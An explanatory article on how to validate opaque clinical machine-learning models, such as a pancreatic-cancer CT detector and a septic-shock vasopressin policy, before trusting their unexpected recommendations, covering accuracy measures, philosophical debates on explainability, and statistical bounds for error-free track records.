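# Validating an opaque clinical model before trusting its novel recommendations

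## What has to be shown before a model's unexpected advice is trusted

A clinical model is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as a scan or the last few hours of intensive care readings, and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommended treatment. Developers now build many of these models by machine learning, fitting a large set of numerical parameters to past examples instead of writing rules by hand. The result is often an opaque model, or "black box", whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not how the model gets from one to the other.

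When an opaque model's output matches what the doctor already thought, the missing reasons matter little. They matter more when the recommendation is novel, meaning a diagnosis or treatment that competent clinicians seeing the same patient would not have proposed. Clinicians could question a colleague's reasons for a surprising proposal, but an opaque model gives them no reasons to question. The case for acting on its advice therefore has to rest on other evidence, chiefly how such advice has turned out before.

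### Two opaque models

In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe PANDA, an imaging model that analyses CT scans taken without contrast dye. These scans are common and cheap, but specialists had long thought it impossible to identify pancreatic cancer on them. The team trained PANDA on 3,208 patients from one Shanghai centre. A radiologist outlined the tumours on the same patients' contrast-enhanced scans, where tumours are easier to see, and software transferred the outlines to the plain scans. PANDA locates the pancreas, detects any lesion in it and classifies the lesion as one of eight types. In a separate test on chest scans, some of which did not include the tumour, PANDA flagged 75% of the cancers outside the scanned area from secondary signs such as a widened pancreatic duct.

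PANDA outlines the lesion it detects, which is why Cao and colleagues call it interpretable. The outline helps a radiologist know where to look, but PANDA is still opaque in the sense that the outline doesn't explain why the network classed the tissue as cancer rather than inflammation.

The treatment example concerns septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors usually start with the drug norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, but when to add it is unsettled. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning, which derives a rule for a series of decisions from scores given to their results. Their study, OVISS, covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. According to a summary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation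 in Septic Shock* (ESICM, 2025), the training group was 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. According to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, the model uses 14 measurements of the patient's current state, and the scoring subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose.

The resulting rule differs a good deal from practice. According to Lesnick's summary of the OVISS paper for JournalFeed, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. For at least 56% of patients, then, the model recommended a drug that their doctors never gave. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37 in practice).

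### Opacity of training and of a single output

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) borrows Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data produced the model's parameters. Inference opacity means that they cannot explain why the model produces a particular output from a given input.

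Training opacity matters most to whoever certifies or updates the model. Small changes in the training data, even in the order of the examples, can alter the final parameters, so nobody can deduce in advance how a retrained version will behave. One version's track record is therefore not enough to validate the next. Cao and colleagues were right to test PANDA on a further 4,110 patients after retraining it to reduce false alarms.

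Inference opacity is the problem clinicians face at the bedside. Hatherley and colleagues say it leads to what the philosopher Maya Krishnan calls the reconciliation problem, in which clinicians who cannot follow a model's reasoning have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. Philosophers dispute how much this matters if the results are good. Software can explain a recommendation after the fact, and the OVISS team used a tool that ranks the measurements by their influence on the recommendation. Such tools approximate the model from its inputs and outputs but do not replicate its internal workings.

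*Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) holds that an opaque model typically needs to be supported by larger and more representative data than an interpretable one, partly because a deep neural network can completely memorise a small training set, even one with random labels. Good results on cases the model has already seen may therefore reflect only memorisation.

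### What the accuracy figures measure

Checking whether a model is right requires a reference standard, the best available way to establish the truth about a case. PANDA's main tests used laboratory examination of tissue for patients with lesions and two years of follow-up for the healthy controls. Sometimes the standard has to be expert opinion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model for reading retinal photographs whose developers checked it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Such a panel is a sensible judge of ordinary cases but is poorly suited to novel findings, because it will mark the model wrong for detecting something that no specialist can see.

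Cao and colleagues ran PANDA on the scans of 16,420 consecutive patients and checked its output against tissue results or the ordinary clinical diagnosis. They at first counted 156 false alarms. A team of specialists then reviewed them and found that 80 were real abnormalities in or around the pancreas that deserved a radiologist's attention.

Once there is a reference standard, the usual measures can be calculated. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, which is what a doctor needs to know when the model flags a patient. Among those 16,420 patients, 44 had the most common and most deadly form of pancreatic cancer. PANDA's sensitivity for it was 95.5% (42 of the 44), and its specificity was 99.8%. Its positive predictive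 value was only 56.0%, or about 42 correct flags out of 75.

A specificity of 99.8% and a wrong flag nearly half the time are compatible because the disease is rare. Writing $p$ for the share of people who have it,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

As $p$ shrinks, the healthy people in the second term far outnumber the sick. Cao and colleagues calculate the effect for adults in general, of whom 13 in 100,000 have the cancer. Even with the upgraded version's specificity of 99.9%, they expect 11 correct flags and 100 false ones per 100,000 tests, a positive predictive value of about 10%. Figures from routine use look worse still, though they count different things. *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, Wang's report for the *New York Times*, describes a hospital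 in Ningbo where PANDA had analysed more than 180,000 scans. It had issued about 1,400 alerts, of which doctors thought about 300 worth following up, and had helped them find about two dozen cancers, or fewer than two per hundred alerts.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers to which it gives a 90% probability should be correct. Good calibration overall is not enough to justify trusting surprising advice, because the model may be much less accurate where clinicians disagree with it. A model might give 1,000 answers a probability of 90% each and get 900 right, which is perfect calibration overall. If clinicians agreed with 950 of those answers, and 880 of the 950 were right, then only 20 of the 50 they disagreed with were right, or 40%.

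### Three kinds of novel recommendation

How far evidence can reach depends on what the model has recommended.

A checkable finding is a novel diagnosis that a further test, or time, can confirm or refute. PANDA's flags are checkable because a contrast scan or a biopsy can confirm or refute each one, even if nobody knows why it appeared. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, a paper on the ethics of such systems, treats independent confirmation by the physician as one of two conditions that make the use of a black box permissible. It compares this to a spelling checker, whose user can see the mistake once it is underlined. In principle, researchers can get close to the best possible evidence for such findings by following up every novel flag and counting how many are confirmed.

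A model's unexpected findings can be confirmed only if somebody follows them up. Among the 16,420 patients, PANDA detected 26 lesions that doctors had missed at the first visit. Ordinary care had since found eight. The study team invited the other patients for an MRI scan, but because of the pandemic only one came, and surgeons removed a 1.5-centimetre tumour from that patient. Confirming a lesion also does not show whether detecting it helps the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, found no imaging research showing that deploying such a model leads to earlier-stage diagnosis, more operable tumours or longer survival.

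An unusual choice, such as early vasopressin, is a novel treatment recommendation that some clinicians have followed in similar patients, so outcomes exist. No later test can show whether starting vasopressin at hour four was right for a particular patient, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can instead compare groups. In the OVISS data, patients whose treatment had matched the model's recommendation had lower odds of dying in hospital (an odds ratio of 0.81). But doctors may have had reasons for their choices that the records don't contain, so the patients who received early vasopressin may have differed from the rest to begin with. The intensivist Natalie Achamallah, in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautions that OVISS does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these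 decisions better than clinicians do.

Researchers can often randomise an unusual choice because doctors already consider it acceptable in some patients. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* sets out such a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches between adding vasopressin when the dose of the other drugs is low and adding it when that dose is four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial should show whether adding vasopressin early is a good policy, but it will not test whether the model selects the right patients for it.

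An unprecedented choice is a novel treatment recommendation with no recorded outcomes in similar patients. Clear published cases are hard to find, but a hypothetical example is a model that recommends a drug combination nobody has given to a certain group of transplant patients. Past records cannot provide a comparison, so the only evidence available before a trial is indirect, from pharmacology and from how the model's more ordinary recommendations fared. Unprecedented choices differ from unusual ones by degree, since a treatment that three doctors in ten thousand have tried has recorded outcomes, but too few to be useful. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a model may recommend rare actions where the data support them least, and uses the distance between a model's policy and past practice as an indicator of how much of the policy remains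 untested.

### Why the overall record is not enough

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* opens with an invented case. Alice has advanced cancer. Her doctor thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but an algorithm recommends palliative care for reasons nobody can explain. He follows the algorithm because studies show that its recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than physicians' unaided judgement. It is unclear how well that average applies to Alice.

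Suppose a model and clinicians independently answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 10,000 cases. They agree in 9,500 cases (95%), and 98% of those shared answers are right. In each of the other 500 cases, exactly one side is right because there are only two possible answers. The model might be right in 300 of those 500 cases, or in only 100.

| | Model right in 300 disagreements | Model right in 100 disagreements |
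|---|---|---|
| Shared answers that are right | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Model's overall accuracy | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Clinicians' overall accuracy | 95.1% | 97.1% |
| Model's accuracy where the two disagree | 60% | 20% |

When the model's advice in the disagreement cases goes from mostly right to mostly wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only two points, a difference few readers of a study would worry about. Disagreements make up 5% of the cases, so a 40-point drop in accuracy among them lowers the total by just two points.

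Overall accuracy does not determine how often the model is right when it disagrees. If all 9,500 shared answers were right, a model with the same 96.1% overall accuracy would be right in only 110 of the 500 disagreements, or 22%. The agreement rate does not settle the question either, because it is 95% in all of these examples. Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same point with a constructed example about AI systems that grade clinical notes. Two graders each agree with clinicians on 95 notes out of 100, but one misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five and wrongly flags five safe ones.

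Comparing the model and clinicians on the same cases provides better evidence, and it gives Alice's doctor a stronger argument than it first seems. The model and clinicians score the same on cases where they agree, so any difference in their scores must come from cases where they disagree. On yes-or-no questions, a model that beats the clinicians overall must be right in more than half of those disagreements.

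But a model can beat clinicians overall and still usually be wrong when it flags a disease they did not suspect. Suppose that in 350 of the 500 disagreements, the clinicians suspected a disease that the model did not flag, and the model was right in 280. In the other 150, the model flagged a disease that the clinicians had not suspected, and it was right in 20. The model is still right in 300 of the 500, but only 13% of its novel findings are correct. Similarly, Alice's algorithm could have a better average than doctors because it did well for patients for whom it recommended more treatment than their doctors did, while doing badly for patients like her.

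So a model's track record has to be assessed separately for disagreements, and within those, separately for the kind of advice in question. Published results seldom make this easy. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon whom Wang interviewed, said that some of the tumours PANDA caught in the 2023 study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. Those tumours count towards the model's sensitivity, but they don't show whether the flags that would surprise a radiologist are reliable. Abou Mrad and colleagues want reviewers to check a random sample of agreements as well, because a review confined to disagreements would miss every shared error, including all 190 in the example.

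The arithmetic also depends on someone being able to establish who was right, which is feasible for a checkable finding but much harder for a treatment. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether to trust a model's unexpected advice. Philosophers argue over whether reliability can justify trust without understanding, and statisticians can work out how many cases a track record needs. Researchers can compare a model's output with past diagnoses or treatment records, follow up its findings in new patients, or randomise patients to care with and without it. Experiments show how well clinicians review advice they did not expect, and systems already in use show what happens when physicians' review is gradually reduced.

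## Whether good results can justify trust without understanding

Alice's doctor followed advice that nobody could explain, because patients had done better on average when their doctors took such advice. Philosophers disagree about whether that was reason enough. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Luciano Floridi and Alex John London came up repeatedly as figureheads. Floridi would make explainability a fifth principle of biomedical ethics, alongside autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice, while London thinks accuracy matters more than explainability.

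### London's argument from medical practice

London's 2019 argument starts from structural engineering, where people rightly expect experts to give reasons. Engineers understand the materials and forces in a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand. Doctors seldom understand the body that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

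He adds that medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. Developers usually have a theory of how a new drug should work, yet about half of the drugs that reach the last phase of testing fail there. Doctors' own judgement can be opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say what the adjustment is based on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide otherwise.

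London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing is a better reason to trust a model than an explanation is. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it means more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary tests. He regards a blanket preference for simpler models as a "lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some benefit to weigh against those harms.

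He wants regulators to limit each model to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to compare models with standard care in prospective trials that measure patients' outcomes. These conditions matter a great deal for novel recommendations. When a scan-reading model is tested, doctors would have read most of the scans the same way, and it isn't obvious that the model's surprising readings count as the same task.

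### What a trial of a drug guarantees

A lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, but even an unchanged model's performance depends on the equipment and staff that supply its inputs. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, give the example of Google's model for detecting diabetic eye disease. After training on sharp, well-lit and perfectly centred photographs, it was about 90% accurate, roughly the same as a human. In clinics, many photographs were dim, blurred or off-centre, and the model often could not read them.

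Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic of the drug analogy, who argues that researchers can often claim the effect measured in a drug trial will carry over to ordinary practice, but a model's performance may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a fault in the particular algorithm and its training data, which users can detect if developers are open about how they built and tested it. They are right that explaining the outputs would not fix the fault, since no explanation would have improved the lighting in those clinics. But the model still needs to be tested again in each new setting, which is not required of lithium.

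More importantly, everyone in the treatment group of a lithium trial gets lithium, whereas patients in a trial of a model get whatever the model recommends for each of them. Suppose doctors use a model's advice for 1,000 patients, and it recommends something ordinary for 950 and something novel for 50. The ordinary advice saves 40 lives by catching oversights, and the novel advice causes five deaths. There would be 35 fewer deaths than among 1,000 similar patients treated without the model. The trial's overall result would favour the model, and doctors couldn't tell from it that the novel advice was killing people.

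Berman Chan raises another objection to the analogy between opaque models and drugs in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works but does know why she chose it for this patient. She can look up who took part in the trials and how many of them improved. With an opaque model, she doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the participants in a trial.

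Chan makes a further point that weakens this answer for novel treatments. If published trials support the recommended treatment for the patient's condition, the doctor can read them instead of relying on the model. But if the only trials concern other illnesses, she has only the model's general record to go on. Unlike lithium, an unprecedented choice has no trials of its own, so the analogy is weakest for novel recommendations, which most need support.

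### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a person can be justified in trusting a thermometer without knowing why mercury expands. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version for computational methods called computational reliabilism, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended it to medicine. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that compares voices and faces for criminal courts.

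They sort the evidence that an algorithm is reliable into three types of "reliability indicator":

- Technical indicators include accuracy, calibration, tests on representative data, robustness to unusual inputs and the quality of the software.
- Scientific indicators concern whether established knowledge gives any reason to think that the output can be worked out from the input.
- Social indicators include peer review, professional standards, certification of the people who use the system and acceptance after debate.

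Accuracy is therefore only part of the case for trusting a model. Durán and colleagues discuss a 2016 algorithm by Wu and Zhang that reportedly told criminals from other people by their faces with about 90% accuracy. Law enforcement had supplied the photographs of criminals, while the others came from the web, so the algorithm may have learned to tell two kinds of photograph apart. No respectable theory supports inferring criminality from a face, and the study had not been peer reviewed. Software could still have highlighted the facial features the algorithm relied on, so explaining its outputs would not have exposed the problem.

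Durán and colleagues admit that some indicators may be unavailable, for example when the software is proprietary, and that there is no objective way to weigh one against another. Novel advice makes the weighing harder. Specialists thought PANDA's task was impossible, so a scientific indicator would have counted against the model before anyone tested it. Strong evidence of one type can make up for weak evidence of another. But a recommendation that surprises every expert has little support from established science or professional acceptance, so the case for trusting it depends almost entirely on the technical tests.

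Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, is concerned with how confident a user should be. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be a doctor's credence that a system is trustworthy, and $r$ the objective probability that it currently meets the standards its designers set for it. A way of assessing the system is reliable if it usually leads to credences that satisfy

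$$|c - r| \le \varepsilon$$

for some small margin $\varepsilon$. The doctor's credence is justified if she reached it by a reliable way of assessing the system.

Computational reliabilism concerns the reliability of the algorithm, whereas Ferrario's account concerns the reliability of the user's way of judging the whole system. His account also allows $r$ to change over time as patients and practice change. A doctor who has seen no interruption for months might be sure that a system will not crash, yet have little confidence in its accuracy after a few mislabelled images. In principle, researchers could measure how well users' confidence tracks the system's real quality. But $c$ and $r$ both describe the system as a whole, so a doctor with a fully justified credence of 0.9 in the system still has no such figure for the recommendation in front of her.

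### The reference-class objection

PANDA's hospital test shows why that figure is hard to give. PANDA was right about almost every patient, but only 56% of its flags for the most common pancreatic cancer were correct. The rate could be different again among flags that would have surprised a good radiologist. A surprising flag belongs to all three groups, and each group gives a different probability that the flag is correct.

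A model can be reliable overall but unreliable in the class to which a surprising output belongs. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem, and philosophers raise a related objection, the generality problem, against reliabilism as a whole. Computational reliabilism tolerates occasional errors if the algorithm is reliable overall, but overall reliability gives little reason to trust surprising outputs if the errors are concentrated among them. There is good reason to expect some concentration. If a model and a doctor each answer 95% of the same yes-or-no questions correctly, each is right in exactly half of their disagreements, so the model's accuracy in those cases is 50%.

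The natural reply is to demand reliability within the relevant class, and forensic voice comparison shows how that can work. Durán and colleagues describe an expert who has to compare a suspect's voice with a recording linked to a crime. The expert collects recordings of known speakers made under similar conditions, such as the same language, background noise and type of telephone. The expert uses some of these recordings to calibrate the system and the rest to test it, so the test measures performance in conditions like those of the case. A system tested only on native speakers of American English has unknown reliability for anyone else, however well it scored.

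The medical equivalent would be to test a model on earlier cases in which it gave the same kind of advice for similar patients and their doctors disagreed with it. This is the right test to require, but it is harder to carry out in medicine than in forensic work. A forensic laboratory can form many test pairs from recordings of known speakers. A hospital has to wait for disagreements, and can count them only if doctors recorded their own opinions before seeing the model's advice. It then has to find out whether the doctor or the model was right.

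Judging a model by its results also requires knowing which cases are alike, and opacity makes that difficult. Durán and colleagues mention a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Such a classifier could do well on ordinary photographs but fail badly on huskies in snow. Testers who didn't know about the snow would have had no reason to examine those huskies separately. Doctors choosing a reference class for an opaque model face much the same problem. They may match patients by age and diagnosis when the model's errors depend on the make of the scanner.

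How well reliabilism can answer the objection therefore depends on the recommendation. For findings that can be checked, hospitals can build a track record for a class of similar recommendations, though they may still define the class badly. For unusual choices the record is hard to interpret, and for unprecedented ones there are no past cases in the class.

### The case for models that people can follow

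London's charge of lethal prejudice depends on the assumption that an interpretable model, whose workings people can follow, will be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls that trade-off a myth. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, report her view that simpler models often perform as well as deep neural networks, particularly on structured data with meaningful features, which is common in medicine. She adds that developers who can see what a model is doing can process the data better for the next version, which may make it more accurate. Rudin would therefore keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless somebody has shown that no interpretable model can match them.

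If she is right, much of the dilemma disappears. An interpretable model can still produce a surprising result, but a doctor can see what produced it and reject it if it reflects how past patients happened to be treated, as with a pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) also prefers interpretability by design to both reliabilism and explanations added later. He thinks opacity matters because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings and harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it.

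Rudin's case seems strongest for tables of measurements and weaker for scans, where deep networks still perform best, although she and Joanna Radin cite image models that became interpretable without losing much accuracy. London has a separate worry that people who can read a model's associations may mistake them for causes, which applies to Rudin's models too. For example, a readable rule linking a drug to survival doesn't show that giving the drug will help.

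Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that, even if the trade-off is real, an accurate model helps patients only if clinicians use its advice well. People often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake and people who find it opaque. Clinicians are therefore likely to reject a surprising recommendation from an opaque model.

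A less accurate model could lead to more correct decisions if doctors follow it more often. On a yes-or-no question, a doctor who switches to the model's answer either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. Suppose an opaque model is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with doctors, but they follow it in only 20, picked more or less at random. They correct 14 mistakes and make six new ones, a net gain of eight. Suppose an interpretable model is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, but doctors follow it in 60. They correct 36 mistakes and make 24 new ones, a net gain of 12. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard conclude that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice.

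This is a good objection to judging models by accuracy alone, but a weaker one to London, who also asked for trials that measure patients' outcomes. Doctors' reluctance can also protect patients, as it would if the opaque model were right in only 20 of the 100 disagreements. Patients may not share that reluctance. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings.

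### Whether physicians owe patients reasons

Chan argues that opaque advice can be reliable and still leave the patient with worse care. Patients sometimes refuse to believe an upsetting diagnosis, and a doctor who can explain it has a better chance of persuading them to accept treatment. Patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to stick with a treatment, which matters when the side effects are unpleasant. Treating people with dignity also means giving them informative answers. Chan makes an exception for patients in desperate situations, who have little to lose and may give informed consent to opaque advice much as they would to an experimental therapy.

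In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) ties the duty to shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. In an example he borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor knows that the model is accurate and can describe the side effects, but cannot tell her why this operation should work better for her than a less drastic one, which is likely to be her first question. Holm accepts that validation alone may justify relying on a model in some cases, but thinks shared decisions require more.

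The duty is weaker when a finding can be checked. If a model flags a patient's pancreas and an MRI scan then reveals a tumour, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the MRI without knowing the model's reasons. Patients also already accept some gaps in explanation, and Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque outputs with idiopathic diagnoses, which have no known cause. They complain that many arguments for explainability equate using an opaque model with letting it decide alone.

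The duty is harder to meet for treatments, though doctors can meet some of it without knowing how the model works. Rosalind McDougall, whom Chan cites, worries that a model's ranking of treatments may hide a judgement about values, such as putting a longer life ahead of less suffering. Developers can disclose that judgement when they have written it into the scoring, as with the vasopressin model, whose published scores gave a death far more weight than a reduction in drug dose. The woman with breast cancer could then learn which outcomes the model was designed to favour, but she still would not know why it predicted that the larger operation would achieve them for her. The best substitute for that explanation would be evidence about how similar women fared after each operation.

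### Explanations added after the fact

Post hoc explanations are meant to supply the missing reasons without replacing the model. A common form is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Holm describes an "interpretability gap" in such maps. They show which areas were influential, but doctors have to guess which features of those areas mattered. Doctors are likely to assume they were the ones they would have noticed themselves. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Holm quotes, would rather developers test their models rigorously on many different populations than explain single outputs.

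Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring report that Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise an output without giving the real reasons for it. Rudin argues that such explanations must be partly wrong, since one that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. In one study, explanation software produced reassuring accounts of untrained models.

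Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring think these critics set too high a standard. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. A simplified account can still help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's measurements were different. Holm makes a similar point with the ideal gas law, which describes real gases inaccurately but still helps people understand them. Experiments on how explanations affect users' decisions have given mixed results.

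When a doctor already doubts a recommendation, an explanation is probably more useful as a warning than as support. If the heat map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray, she has a good reason to dismiss the output. A highlighted pancreas shows only that the model used a relevant part of the image, which is also true of many wrong diagnoses. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard likewise say that highlighted features give a physician little reason to accept an output, particularly one she disagrees with. Explanations are unreliable even as warnings, because the software can fail to reveal that a model depends on a spurious pattern.

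Theunissen and Browning propose "institutional explanations", which describe how people designed the model, what data they used, where it works and who checks it over time. A doctor using a skin cancer model, for example, should know that its training images came mostly from light-skinned people. This information helps a doctor decide which reference class a patient belongs to, though it doesn't explain any single output. For a surprising recommendation, it may be more useful than a heat map.

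### When the doctor and the model still disagree

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens compare a clinician's disagreement with a model to a disagreement between peers, though only the clinician can give reasons. The clinician may defer to the model because it has a good record, or reject its recommendation and risk being accused of negligence if it turns out to have been right.

Chan suggests that the doctor consult a colleague. If the discussion persuades her that the model is right, she now has her own reasons for the recommendation, which resolves the difficulty. If she remains unconvinced, he thinks she may properly keep advising the patient according to her own judgement. She may also tell the patient about the disagreement, explain that nobody can follow the model's reasoning, and let the patient decide.

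A second opinion works well when the first doctor has overlooked something a colleague can see. It is much less informative about a novel recommendation, which the colleague would probably not have proposed either. Suppose a model disagrees with a doctor and has a 40% chance of being right. If the model is wrong, a second doctor will agree with the first 95% of the time. If the model is right because the first doctor missed something visible, the second will agree with the first only 30% of the time, so their agreement should lower the chance that the model is right to about 17%. But if the model has detected something doctors generally cannot see, the second doctor may agree with the first 90% of the time even though both are mistaken, and their agreement then lowers the chance only to about 39%.

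The second doctor may therefore help most by suggesting a test. A doctor can act on a checkable finding without believing it, since even a 10% chance of pancreatic cancer could justify an MRI scan. For an unusual treatment, she can look for a colleague who has used it in similar patients and ask how those patients did. Neither option is available for an unprecedented treatment, and Chan's advice to rely on one's own judgement is most persuasive there.

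Letting the patient decide respects their autonomy, but it gives them a problem the doctor could not solve. The patient needs to know how often the model has been right when it contradicted doctors in this way, and how many such cases that figure is based on.

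## How many cases a track record needs

A track record with no serious errors rules out only high error rates. The more cases it covers, the lower the rates it can rule out. Suppose doctors check a model's advice in 300 cases and find no serious errors, meaning advice that would have badly harmed a patient who followed it. A model that makes one such error in every 500 cases, on average, has a better than even chance of making none in 300.

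### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance of a serious error in any one case, and assume the cases are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance of $n$ cases without an error is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

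$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. A clean record of 300 cases gives an upper bound of 1%, and one of 30,000 cases gives 1 in 10,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that other confidence levels are possible. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

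The bound for novel advice is much weaker. If the model and the doctors disagreed in 5% of the 300 cases, there were only 15 disagreements. The other 285 cases show how the model performs when it agrees with doctors. The approximation is too rough for $n = 15$, but the exact equation shows that having no serious errors in 300 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of up to about 18% among recommendations that contradicted a doctor.

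| Upper bound wanted | Clean disagreements needed | Total cases, if 5% are disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 600 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because a good model can easily fail the test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% that the test is meant to rule out, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 disagreements without an error. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who calibrate their system to pass. Developers of a clinical model could do this by making it contradict doctors less often, which would make its record look better but leave fewer disagreements to learn from.

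### Bringing in earlier knowledge

The probability that the error rate is below 1% depends partly on what was believed about the rate before anyone counted the cases, so the 1% bound alone does not show that this probability is 95%. Bayesian statistics expresses that earlier belief as a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate, and combines it with the data to give a second distribution, the posterior.

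For an error rate, the usual choice of prior is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. They work roughly like $a$ errors and $b$ correct answers already seen. After $r$ errors in $n$ new cases,

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Beta}(a+r,\;b+n-r)$$

After $n$ cases with no errors, the posterior mean of the error rate is $a/(a+b+n)$, which is also the probability of an error in the next case. For three people with different priors, the table gives the value that the model's error rate has a 95% probability of being below.

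| Starting opinion about novel advice | Prior | After 15 clean disagreements | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error rate is equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 17% | 1.0% |
| Sceptical, as if 8 of 20 had been serious errors | Beta(8, 12) | 35% | 4.1% |
| Favourable, as if 1 of 100 had been | Beta(1, 99) | 2.6% | 0.7% |

After 15 cases, the answer depends mostly on the starting opinion. After 300, the data matter much more, but the sceptic would still need about 1,300 clean disagreements to reach a bound of 1%.

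No prior is neutral enough to be the obvious choice. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compared several priors that statisticians use to represent little or no information. With no events in 10 patients, the 95% bound ranged from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior. The paper recommends basing the prior on real information instead. In its example, a contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives 0.11%.

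That prior is reasonable if the two agents are alike. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also treats the relevance of earlier evidence as the main issue. It covers drugs, but the same reasoning applies to clinical models. Reviewers of two diabetes drugs accepted the use of adult data in analysing trials in children because the underlying disease is similar, though it progresses differently. For a model, the closest equivalent would be disagreements in which the same version gave the same kind of advice at another hospital with similar patients.

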